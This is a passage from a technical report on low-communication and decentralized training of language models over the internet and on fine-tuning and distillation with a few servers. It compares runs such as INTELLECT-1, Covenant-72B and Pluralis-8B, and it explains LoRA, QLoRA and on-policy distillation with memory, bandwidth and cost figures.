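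Horoi and colleagues change how the groups' updates are combined, which matters more as the number of groups grows and their updates conflict. They treat the update to each table of parameters as a set of independent directions, each with its own strength. In an ordinary average, a few strong directions can dominate. Iso-C, a method from research on merging fine-tuned models, gives all directions the same strength, so strengths of 5, 3 and 1 would all become 3. Their method, IsoLoCo, adds Nesterov momentum to Iso-C. It needs extra computation at each outer step but no extra messages.

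Decoupled DiLoCo uses a simpler correction, in which the synchronizer averages the lengths and directions of updates separately so that disagreement among many learners doesn't shrink the step. With ordinary averaging, two updates of equal length at right angles have an average only 71% as long as either.

### Every group needs a full copy

All these methods are forms of data parallelism, in which every group must hold the entire model. DiLoCo makes this harder because it needs more memory than ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues count 12 bytes per parameter for ordinary training, with 4 for the parameter itself and 8 for AdamW's two running averages. DiLoCo adds 4 for the last shared version of the parameter and 4 for the outer momentum, bringing the total to 20.

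A 70-billion-parameter model would need 1,400 gigabytes in each group, while a server with eight H100s has 640 on its chips. Streaming DiLoCo can keep the last two items in the server's ordinary memory and load only the fragment it is about to synchronize, but the remaining 840 gigabytes still need two servers. A single server could train a model of at most about 50 billion parameters this way, and in practice a smaller one, because the chips also need room for gradients and activations. Storing some of these numbers with fewer bits would raise that limit.

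The memory requirement is far higher for the largest mixture-of-experts models because it depends on total parameters. For a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, each group would need 33.6 terabytes, the memory of 420 H100s. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) concludes that participants without large clusters have to split the model among themselves.

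### Splitting the layers between sites

In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only a few consecutive layers of the model. An ordinary pipeline stops if one machine fails, and runs no faster than its slowest machine. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) assigns each stage of the pipeline to several machines that hold the same layers. For every small batch, a separate program chooses one machine per stage, sending more work to faster ones. If a machine disappears, the program sends its batch to another in the same stage. Machines also move from stages with spare capacity to stages that have fallen behind, after downloading the layers they need.

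A machine in this system doesn't need memory for the whole model, but it has to send data for every token. Each stage sends its activations to the next stage in the forward pass and returns gradients of the same size to the previous stage in the backward pass. The machines can't hold these messages for 100 steps, because the receiving stage has nothing to work on until they arrive.

Suppose 128 servers train the 70-billion-parameter model in four stages, with 32 servers in each. Each server then needs only about 210 gigabytes of memory to hold its quarter of the model and optimizer data. In each step it handles about 125,000 tokens, each with 8,192 activations. At 16 bits per activation, a server in a middle stage sends about 2 gigabytes forward and 2 gigabytes back. Sending this data takes 33 seconds at 1 Gbps, while the arithmetic takes 4 seconds.

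This imbalance is smaller in larger models, because doubling the width of the layers roughly quadruples the arithmetic per token but only doubles the size of the activations. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law. Even at 70 billion parameters, an office connection would be much too slow without compression.

Activations are hard to compress. A training run can make up later for a gradient it leaves out now, but a token's activations are useful only while that token passes through the model. Errors also build up from layer to layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) solves this by changing the model. The researchers' company, Pluralis Research, uses the method for what it calls Protocol Models, which many participants train together without any of them having to hold the whole model.

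The method relies on the way a transformer layer works, which is to add its output to the running total it received from earlier layers. Ramasinghe and colleagues force all layers to write their outputs in the same small set of directions, known as a subspace. If there are k such directions, k numbers are enough to describe everything that the layers have added, even if the full list of activations has d numbers. All machines hold a table U that converts between the two forms:

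sent: z = (x − f)U

rebuilt: x = zUᵀ + f

Here x is the full list of activations for a token, and f is a fixed part that every machine can look up from the token and its position. For d = 8,192 and k = 82, the message is 100 times smaller. The receiver rebuilds the activations exactly, apart from rounding, because the sender left out only directions that the layers never use. The backward pass uses the same table for gradients. The software slowly adjusts the directions during training, because a poor set would limit what the model can learn.

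In Snewin's example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters, from *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, the activations for one text of about 4,000 tokens take up 67 megabytes and take about 5 seconds to send over a 100 megabit-per-second connection. Compression reduces the sending time to 0.05 seconds. For the four-stage example, it would reduce the 33 seconds of traffic per step to about a third of a second.

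Servers that hold the same layers still have to average their gradients. Pluralis uses PowerSGD, which approximates an m × n table of gradients as the product of two thin tables with only r × (m + n) numbers in total. In its run, this made the messages 64 times smaller. In the 70-billion-parameter example, each server would still receive about 1.1 gigabytes per step, which takes almost 9 seconds at 1 Gbps. Servers with such a connection would also have to average less often, as in DiLoCo.

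If a machine fails during the averaging in Pluralis's system, the others keep the parts they have finished and carry on, because failures are so frequent that repeating the exchange would take too long. This leaves machines in the same stage with slightly different parameters, so after every five gradient steps they also average a small selection of the parameters themselves. A machine that joins late must first download its layers from another machine in the stage. It can start up to five rounds out of date, but if the download takes longer than that, it has to begin again.

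## What low-communication training has achieved and what it costs

Several groups have trained language models with billions of parameters over ordinary internet connections. Their chips lost fairly little time to communication, but the models were well behind the best ones available at the time. Slow connections explain only part of that gap, because these runs also used far fewer chips than the leading companies use.

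### Runs over the internet

In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens. Up to 14 participants took part at a time, each with eight H100s. They used DiLoCo and exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps. *Covenant-72B* reports that each round of this run had about 38 minutes of training and 8.3 minutes of exchange, so the chips spent 82% of their time training. Epoch AI puts the exchange at 7 minutes.

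INTELLECT-1 was a weak model. It scored 32.7% on MMLU in the Covenant team's tests, where guessing would get about 25%. Llama 2 7B, a smaller model that Meta had trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7%. But Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute. The small size of the training run therefore probably hurt INTELLECT-1 more than the internet connections did.

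Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research trained with DeMo, did worse. After 1.2 trillion tokens, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. The Covenant team tested a version from the first training run, so later versions may be better.

Pluralis Research splits a model's layers among the participants. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that it held a public run in 2025 with a model of 7.5 billion parameters. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the next run, Pluralis-8B, in which 330 contributed machines, most with consumer GPUs, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Anyone could apply, but a program run by Pluralis admitted the machines and assigned them to layers.

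The training loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre. For the same peak chip speed, the system processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 cluster would. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, learning suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed an averaging round, and it recovered once the failing machines were gone.

But the amount of compute was small. Avraham and colleagues report 170,000 tokens per second and 4.2 tokens per trillion FLOP of pooled capacity. These figures imply that the machines had a combined peak speed of about 41 H100s and reached 22% utilization. Three eight-GPU H100 servers in one cluster could have done the same arithmetic in about a month, for roughly $53,000 at late-November rental prices.

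### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI finished the largest of these models, Covenant-72B, in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using SparseLoCo. Each participant needed at least eight B200 GPUs. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20, and at least 70 took part at some point.

Each round had 20 minutes of training (30 steps) and about 70 seconds of communication. Participants could download at up to 500 Mbps and upload at up to 110 Mbps, which was enough because SparseLoCo compressed each update more than 146-fold. The chips spent 94.5% of their time in the training phase, a higher share than in INTELLECT-1, even though the model was seven times as large and participants exchanged updates more than three times as often.

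That percentage doesn't measure chip utilization during training. The published batch size implies about 5.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each B200, only a third more than an H100 achieves at 40% utilization. Participants who finished their 30 steps early may have had to wait for the 20 minutes to end.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so Covenant AI needed protection against useless or harmful updates. A program called Gauntlet measured how much each of a sample of updates lowered the model's loss. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with that on other text. A copied update would usually do no better on the assigned text, and Gauntlet marked down participants whose updates showed this pattern. The software also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single participant could dominate the average. Participants earned cryptocurrency through Bittensor,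 a blockchain network that pays people for contributing compute.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP (6ND) | Typical participant | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | Eight H100s | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Eight B200s | 94.5% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | One consumer GPU | Exchanges overlap with training |
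| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | One A100 | 82% |

Orion-100B is larger than Covenant-72B only in parameter count. Cruz describes it in *Orion-100B* as a test of whether the system works. His company, Macrocosmos, rented 48 A100s in five American data centres and stopped the run after about two days to save money. The system trained about 65% as fast as the same A100s would have in one place. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, it would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did.

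Cruz emphasises the low cost of taking part. The 16 A100s that together held one copy of the model cost about $20 per hour, while a Covenant participant's eight B200s cost about $50. But the eight B200s did about 2.4 times as much arithmetic, so the two systems got nearly the same amount of training per dollar. An H100 in an ordinary cluster at 40% utilization would do about 1.5 times as much per dollar, even at late November's rental price.

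Claims about other large runs are harder to check. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 and would repeat the training in public. But in a comparison on its website, the company calls its system a training framework and Covenant-72B a working model that people can download. Another group on Bittensor planned a trillion-parameter run for May 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). If every participant had to hold a full copy at 12 bytes per parameter, each would need the memory of 150 H100s.

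### Covenant-72B and other models

The Covenant team compared its model with two others of similar size, both trained in ordinary clusters. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly ahead of Llama 2 70B at 65.6% and K2, the 65-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, at 65.5%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it scored 80.6%, behind Llama 2 70B at 84.3% and K2 at 82.9%. Both other models had trained on more text.

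These results show that training over the internet can produce a usable large model. They don't measure how much the slow connections reduce the model's quality, because the three models also differ in their data and training recipes. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to choose much better training text. A fair test would train the same model on the same data in a single cluster.

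Other models from Covenant-72B's time are much better. The early version of Trinity Large, Arcee's 2026 model, scored 87.2% on MMLU with 2.8 times as much training compute as Covenant-72B. The reasoning version of Olmo 3, with a little over twice Covenant-72B's compute, scored 96.2% on MATH, while Covenant-72B's chat version scored 26.3%. The test conditions differ, and much of the gap on MATH comes from Olmo 3's extensive post-training. Jack Clark wrote in issue 449 of his newsletter, *ImportAI*, that people would have enjoyed using a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it might be "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells competing models, but the scores support his view.

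### Google's tests with failures and mixed chips

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google tested low-communication training under more controlled conditions. It trained the same models in the ordinary way and across eight separate groups of chips, called learners. The largest model had 9 billion parameters and trained on 141 billion tokens, and another, with 5 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. Google also tested mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. The two methods produced about equally good models in nearly all cases.

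The best-known result comes from a simulation in which splitting training among eight learners raised the share of chip time spent on useful work from 58% to 88%. In the simulation, each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, a failure stops only the learner it hits. The 58% figure is for ordinary training that can drop broken machines and continue with the rest. If it had to restart after each failure, the share would be 27%.

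Google simulated the failure rate of 1.2 million chips using only about a thousand real ones. It trained models on them and removed part of the batch whenever the simulation produced a failure. At that failure rate, the 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text tests with eight learners and 69.7% with ordinary training. These results are evidence that models can learn well despite frequent failures.

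A newcomer would gain much less from this resilience. By the researchers' rule of thumb, training split across eight learners loses about as much time to failures as ordinary training on an eighth as many chips. But a cluster of 1,000 chips already loses only about 2% of its time to restarts.

Another experiment matters more for scattered chips because it mixed hardware generations. It used real chips, with four learners on TPU v5p (one of Google's own AI chips) and four on another TPU, identified as the v5e in the paper's text but as the v6e in a table caption. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added a further 10% of artificial variation.

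When every exchange waited for all eight learners, the system spent 84% of its time on useful work. When it went ahead with the first learner to report, this rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding a short grace period for late learners kept useful time at 100% and brought the image score back to 37.0%. An owner could therefore combine chips of somewhat different speeds without much loss. However, the model had only 2 billion parameters, and chips combined after a glut could differ far more than these did.

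Another experiment added chips that were available only part of the time, as they might be at night. Training started with four learners and added up to 12 more when the extra chips were available, keeping the total arithmetic the same. Training time fell by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary training with the same extra chips.

### How much compute is lost

Low-communication training can waste compute in two ways. Chips may work more slowly or wait for data, as in the Pluralis and Orion runs. The model may also learn less from each token, because groups of chips train separately and some of their changes to the model conflict. Figures for waiting time don't include this second loss.

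Epoch AI takes its estimate of the second loss from experiments by Charles and colleagues (2025). Going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Eight is three doublings, so each doubling raises the compute needed by about 14%. If that continued, the extra compute for k groups would be

penalty = 1.5^(log₂(k)/3)

The formula gives a factor of 6 for 10,000 groups, the figure Epoch AI mentions. The formula is a naive extrapolation, because nobody has tested anything close to that many. It gives a factor of 2.25 for the 70-billion-parameter run on 64 groups, so the run would take about 38 days instead of 17, even if the connections caused no delay.

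This estimate seems to conflict with Google's finding that eight learners match ordinary training, but the tests may be too coarse to show the difference. Scores on the text tests differed by up to half a point between the two methods, and a 1.5-fold difference in compute may not change them by much more.

Google's researchers also found that low-communication training compares better with ordinary training as models get larger. A likely reason is that large runs use much bigger batches. If eight groups share a batch, each gets only an eighth of it, which may be too little in a small run but can give a fairly accurate gradient in a large one. Larger batches also mean more arithmetic between exchanges, which makes communication easier to overlap with computation. But large runs would usually also need more groups, which raises the loss.

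### Bandwidth and the supply of chips

Epoch AI expects the supply of chips to limit training over the internet before bandwidth does. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple methods to save bandwidth, exchanging updates rarely and sending them as 8-bit numbers. Using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of them would allow a model eight times as large, and 64 times the compute if the training text grew in proportion. Sending updates while the chips keep training could double the model's size again and quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the scale of GPT-4. Nobody has tested all these methods together at that size.

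Gathering enough chips is harder. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralized training networks to reach the frontier this decade, and it uses two comparisons to estimate how far they could grow. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that speed, a 100-day run would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Bitcoin's network of paid participants has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could build an AI site of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these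 comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and that their current growth could last three to six years.

Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin is a close comparison for training. Folding@home's volunteers could work on separate simulations, while training participants have to keep combining their work. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train models, so the $30 billion only shows how much equipment people will buy if a network pays them.

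The runs of 2026 suggest that growth has slowed. Another 20-fold increase would bring the largest run to about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the later documented runs were smaller. Partway through its run, Covenant AI had to lengthen the training schedule because fewer participants joined than it had planned for. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the speed of Covenant's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre, but the batch sizes and timings in the final report imply an average of about 7 × 10¹⁶.

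Participants paid in cryptocurrency earn less for the same work when its price falls. In April 2026 Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor and accused one of its co-founders of controlling the supposedly decentralised network. He sold tokens worth about $10 million, and BlockEden.xyz reports that the token's price fell by 20 to 28%. Other participants restarted the training networks from public code.

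Supporters of decentralized training think payment can attract far more compute than any single company owns. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, points out that Bitcoin mining averaged about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 100 times more than the largest AI computing pools of the time. He argues that the cost of training matters less than the quality of the model, so a huge network could succeed even if it wasted some of its capacity. The largest AI site has since passed one gigawatt, shrinking Bitcoin's lead to about 17-fold.

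Jake Brukhman makes a similar case in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). He cites Covenant-72B and the latest Pluralis run as evidence that training no longer needs a billion-dollar facility, and he argues that a network of people's own devices avoids the cost of cooling. He says the Pluralis run used thousands of GPUs, while Pluralis reports 330 contributed machines. His point about cooling may hold for gaming computers, but not for eight-GPU servers.

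Both men have money at stake. Long's company, Pluralis, builds such a network, and Brukhman founded CoinFund, an investment firm that backs cryptocurrency projects. Their technical claims have proved more accurate than their critics expected, since models with billions of parameters now train over the internet. No example yet supports the claim that these networks can gather more compute than the leading companies.

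### What a glut would change

A glut would supply better machines than the home computers in Pluralis's network. Covenant-72B needed servers with eight fast GPUs, the kind a liquidator would sell after breaking up a cluster. A newcomer who rented all the servers could also do without cryptocurrency payments and most of the checks on strangers.

But cheap servers alone are no reason to train this way, because a glut would make whole clusters cheaper too. Scattered chips have to be cheap enough to make up for the extra compute they need. If the penalty is the only difference, the rent for scattered chips has to be lower by at least

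discount = 1 − 1/penalty

| Separate groups | Compute needed, relative to one cluster | Discount needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 times | 24% |
| 8 | 1.5 times | 33% |
| 20 | 1.8 times | 44% |
| 64 | 2.25 times | 56% |
| 10,000 | 6 times | 83% |

Such discounts were hard to find in late November. SpaceX cut its prices for small clusters, but that may only have removed a premium. A useful discount could still develop if Musk is right that small blocks are getting cheaper while large clusters get more expensive.

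Low-communication training looks most useful for joining a few mid-sized clusters. Eight clusters of 1,000 H100s each could do 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. After the 1.5-fold penalty, that is as useful as 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP done in a single cluster of about 5,300 H100s. Renting the GPUs at a quarter of late November's rate would cost about $13 million. A newcomer could reach roughly the scale of the leading models of 2023 this way without finding one large cluster for rent.

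For a training run on the scale of Grok 4, the extrapolated penalty would raise the number of 1,000-GPU clusters needed for 90 days from about 160 to about 550. Renting those clusters, which would hold more than half a million H100s, would cost roughly $900 million even at a quarter of late November's rent. That many chips is less than 4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a large glut could include them. But one organisation would have to bring hundreds of owners into the same run for three months, and companies with that much money can rent or build large clusters instead. If the penalty really is smaller for larger models, the run would need fewer clusters, but still hundreds.

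Large companies will probably benefit from these methods before newcomers do. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta have done much of the research, partly because it could help them reuse older hardware and cope with failures. Google's researchers propose adding older chips to new training runs. A company that already owns several generations of chips, their sites and the links between them can do this without waiting for a glut or persuading anyone to join. It would also have less reason to sell its old chips, leaving fewer for newcomers to buy.

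## Fine-tuning and distillation on a few servers

A newcomer who starts from an open model can avoid most of the overhead of combining scattered chips, because a fine-tuning job often fits on one or two servers. The compute needed follows the same 6ND rule as in pretraining, but the training text may be a billion tokens or fewer instead of trillions. Memory is usually a harder requirement to meet than compute.

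### Memory for training every parameter

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. With Adam-family optimizers such as AdamW, the usual setup takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, a count that goes back to *ZeRO* (2019).

| What the chips store | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Working copy of the parameter, at 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradient, at 16 bits | 2 |
| Precise copy of the parameter, at 32 bits | 4 |
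| Adam's two running averages, at 32 bits each | 8 |

The 12 bytes per parameter in the DiLoCo calculation covered only the last two rows. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.12 terabytes. Two eight-GPU H100 servers hold 1.28 terabytes, which leaves a little room for activations. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 45 terabytes, which would fill 70 such servers even without activations.

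In *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) describe a mid-sized job at the Korean company Samsung SDS. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1.01 billion tokens of Korean text. One pass through the data took about 84 GPU-hours on 4, 8 or 16 B300s, so extra GPUs shortened the job without changing its cost. Four GPUs finished in 21 hours and sixteen in just over 5. At late November's B300 rent of $10.85 per GPU-hour, the pass would cost about $900. By the 6ND rule, a single H100 server at 40% utilization could do the same arithmetic in about 17 hours for roughly $400, though it would have so little spare memory that it would need to compute many activations twice.

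The job still needed skilled people. In one run, the engineers gave each GPU the same number of records, but the records varied in length. One GPU ran out of text about seven steps before another and started to save the model while the other fifteen were still waiting to exchange gradients with it. All sixteen stalled for three hours, while the monitoring tool showed fifteen of them as fully busy. This wasted 48 GPU-hours, more than half the GPU time needed for a complete pass.

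A server also has ordinary memory, which is slower than GPU memory but much cheaper per gigabyte. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the parameters, gradients and running averages there and sends the GPU one layer at a time. While the GPU works on one layer, the server sends the next and updates the parameters on its main processor. Moving the layers takes the same time whatever the batch size, so a large batch keeps the GPU busy. With 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, the system trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200. In tests on models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, accuracy on mathematics problems was the same as with standard training.

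Fitting a model into memory does not speed up the arithmetic. On an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, MegaTrain processed 341 tokens per second with a 14-billion-parameter model. At that rate, Samsung's billion tokens would take 34 days.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to fit in memory because training needs room for every expert. The system in *OOM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps some experts on the GPUs and streams the others from ordinary memory. On four H100s, it trained a model with 122 billion parameters, while three other systems, including MegaTrain, ran out of ordinary memory on the same model. Kimi K3 is 23 times larger than that model. At MegaTrain's minimum of 12 bytes per parameter, nine servers like Samsung's, with about 4 terabytes of ordinary memory each, could in principle hold it. But MegaTrain and the *OOM* system each run on one server, so somebody would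 first have to extend them to several.

### LoRA and QLoRA

Most of this memory goes on changing the parameters rather than storing them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replace each table of parameters W with

W′ = W + BA

W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The two new tables, B and A, have r(d + k) numbers in total, far fewer than W because r, called the rank, is small. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it has 67 million parameters. At rank 16, B and A together have 262,000, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. After training, the developer can add BA to W permanently, so the model runs as fast as the original.

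Training needs gradients and running averages only for B and A, which together are called an adapter. Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, because anyone who already has the original model needs only the adapter. LoRA also cuts the arithmetic by about a third, from 6N operations per token to a little over 4N, because the software skips the gradients for W.

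The frozen parameters still take up 2 bytes, or 16 bits, each. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stores them in 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values. A pretrained model's parameters mostly follow a bell curve around zero, so QLoRA places more of the 16 values near zero. For each multiplication, the software converts the parameters it needs back to 16 bits. The adapter stays at 16 bits because 4 bits would be too coarse for small corrections. Fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model this way took less than 48 gigabytes of memory, compared with more than 780 for full fine-tuning. *FinLoRA* (2024) reports about 43 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so a single H100 is enough.

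The next table gives the memory needed for frozen or trained parameters and their associated data. It assumes rank-16 adapters with 0.4% as many parameters as the model, and excludes activations.

| Method | 70 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.12 terabytes: two H100 servers | 44.8 terabytes: 70 servers |
| LoRA, 16-bit model | About 145 gigabytes: part of one server | About 5.8 terabytes: ten servers |
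| QLoRA, 4-bit model | About 40 gigabytes: one GPU | About 1.6 terabytes: three servers |

LoRA also reduces the traffic between servers. Suppose two H100 servers in different cities each hold a frozen copy of the 70-billion-parameter model and split a batch of 262,000 tokens. Computing each step takes about 12 seconds. The adapter has about 270 million parameters, so each server sends the other roughly 0.5 gigabytes of gradients, which takes 4 or 5 seconds over a 1 Gbps connection. With full fine-tuning, each server would send 140 gigabytes, which would take almost 19 minutes.

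### When an adapter is enough

An adapter with few parameters can store only a limited amount of new information. The most systematic study of this limit is *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by Thinking Machines, an American AI company that promotes fine-tuning. The company's researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one dataset of instructions and another of worked reasoning, using adapter ranks from 1 to 512. They tried many learning rates for each setting so that a poorly chosen rate would not skew the results.

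High-rank adapters learned almost exactly as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The comparison used loss on text, which detects small differences but doesn't directly measure how useful a model is.

Thinking Machines offers a rough way to estimate how much text an adapter can learn from. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and typical training text contains about 1 bit of unpredictable information per token. A 270-million-parameter adapter could therefore memorise at most about 540 million tokens. The practical limit may be higher, because a model can learn from text without memorising it, but the trillions of tokens used in pretraining would still far exceed it.

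Two LoRA settings matter a good deal. The adapter has to cover the model's wide feed-forward layers, which hold most of its parameters. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse even with the same number of parameters. The best learning rate was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a team that reuses its full fine-tuning rate may wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that several variants designed to improve on LoRA performed about as well as plain LoRA once each had a suitable learning rate.

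Large batches hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and raising the rank did not help. This limits how many scattered servers an owner can use for one LoRA job, because adding servers usually means larger batches.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises several other comparisons that are less favourable to LoRA. Across more than 100 tasks on a small model, LoRA averaged about 2 points below full fine-tuning. In a 2024 study of code and mathematics by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 also fell short of full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap when the training data consisted of instructions, but not when it was a large body of ordinary text. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) suggest that LoRA falls short partly because adapters often use far fewer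 independent directions than their rank allows. They saw this most in training that mixed tasks or added them one after another.

Yet LoRA sometimes does well even on new subject matter. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter model learned recent news as well with a high-rank adapter as with full training. *LLiMba* (2026) describes teaching Sardinian, a Romance language with little text online, to a 3-billion-parameter model on one GPU. All three adapters tested beat full fine-tuning at translating into Sardinian, and the best had a rank of 256. Both models were small, and so were the datasets by pretraining standards. For a newcomer with one server and well-chosen examples, LoRA is probably good enough. Training on tens of billions of tokens probably requires full fine-tuning, and therefore more servers.

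### Distillation in two stages

A stronger model can write the training examples. In the simplest kind of distillation, this teacher model answers many questions, and a student model then trains on the answers as in ordinary fine-tuning.

The first stage is inference, so it splits easily across servers. Each server that can hold the teacher works through its own list of questions without contacting the others, and the owner then collects the text. Suppose the teacher writes 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 16 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes to send over a 1 Gbps connection. If some servers are slow or fail, others can answer the unanswered questions later.

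The second stage runs on one or two servers. Training a 32-billion-parameter student for one pass over the 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 540 H100-hours at 40% utilization, and costs about $1,600 at late November's rental price. By the capacity estimate above, this much text could exceed what a rank-16 adapter can store, so the developer would choose a much higher rank or full fine-tuning.

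Two projects from January 2025 made this method popular for reasoning models. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher.

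The s1 project, led by researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours. The model's score on the same competition rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when software made it reason for longer. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, the final training run would cost about $20. As with DeepSeek-V3, that figure excludes all earlier work, including finding out which of an initial 59,000 questions to keep.

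These scores are dated by late 2026, when much stronger open models are free to download. They still matter because they show how little computing the last step can take.

### On-policy distillation

A student model that trains only on the teacher's answers sees very few mistakes. When it later makes one, it is in a situation its training never covered. On-policy distillation tries to fix this by having the student write the answer and the teacher mark it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the teacher can then guide the student after a wrong turn that a fixed answer would never contain.

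The marking is token by token. For each token x that the student wrote, the software calculates

signal = log P(x, student) − log P(x, teacher)

where P is the probability that each model gave to that token. Suppose the student chose a word with probability 0.5 and the teacher gave it only 0.05. The signal is the logarithm of 10, or about 2.3, and training makes the word less likely in that position. If the teacher had given it 0.5 as well, the signal would be zero. Over many tokens, the average of these signals measures how far the student's behaviour is from the teacher's. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a more informative version that compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, but it requires the teacher to return far more data.

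The student gets a signal on every token, instead of the single mark per answer that is common in reinforcement learning. The teacher's work is also fairly light. It reads a finished answer in one pass instead of writing one, so its chips spend less time waiting for memory. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a post-training system, notes that the teacher can run on separate machines and have a different design from the student. But both models have to divide text into the same tokens, and whoever trains the student needs access to the teacher's probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model can read its probabilities, while companies that sell access to closed models often withhold them.

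Even a good teacher model can give a poor training signal if the student's first lines are wrong, because the teacher may be continuing a text that it would never have written. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) found that in about 30% of the tokens with the largest signals, the two models were not really diverging, and often differed only in wording. The paper's method looks a few tokens ahead to find the real disagreements and spreads the correction over several tokens. It raised average accuracy from 47.8% to 52.2%. On AIME 2024 the score rose from 60% to 63.3%, which is one more problem out of 30, so the improvement could partly be luck.

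### Whether fine-tuning adds ability

How much a newcomer gains from a few cheap servers depends on whether fine-tuning teaches a model new knowledge and skills or mainly brings out what it learned in pretraining. If it mainly brings out what is already there, the best base model the newcomer can download limits what they can do with the servers.

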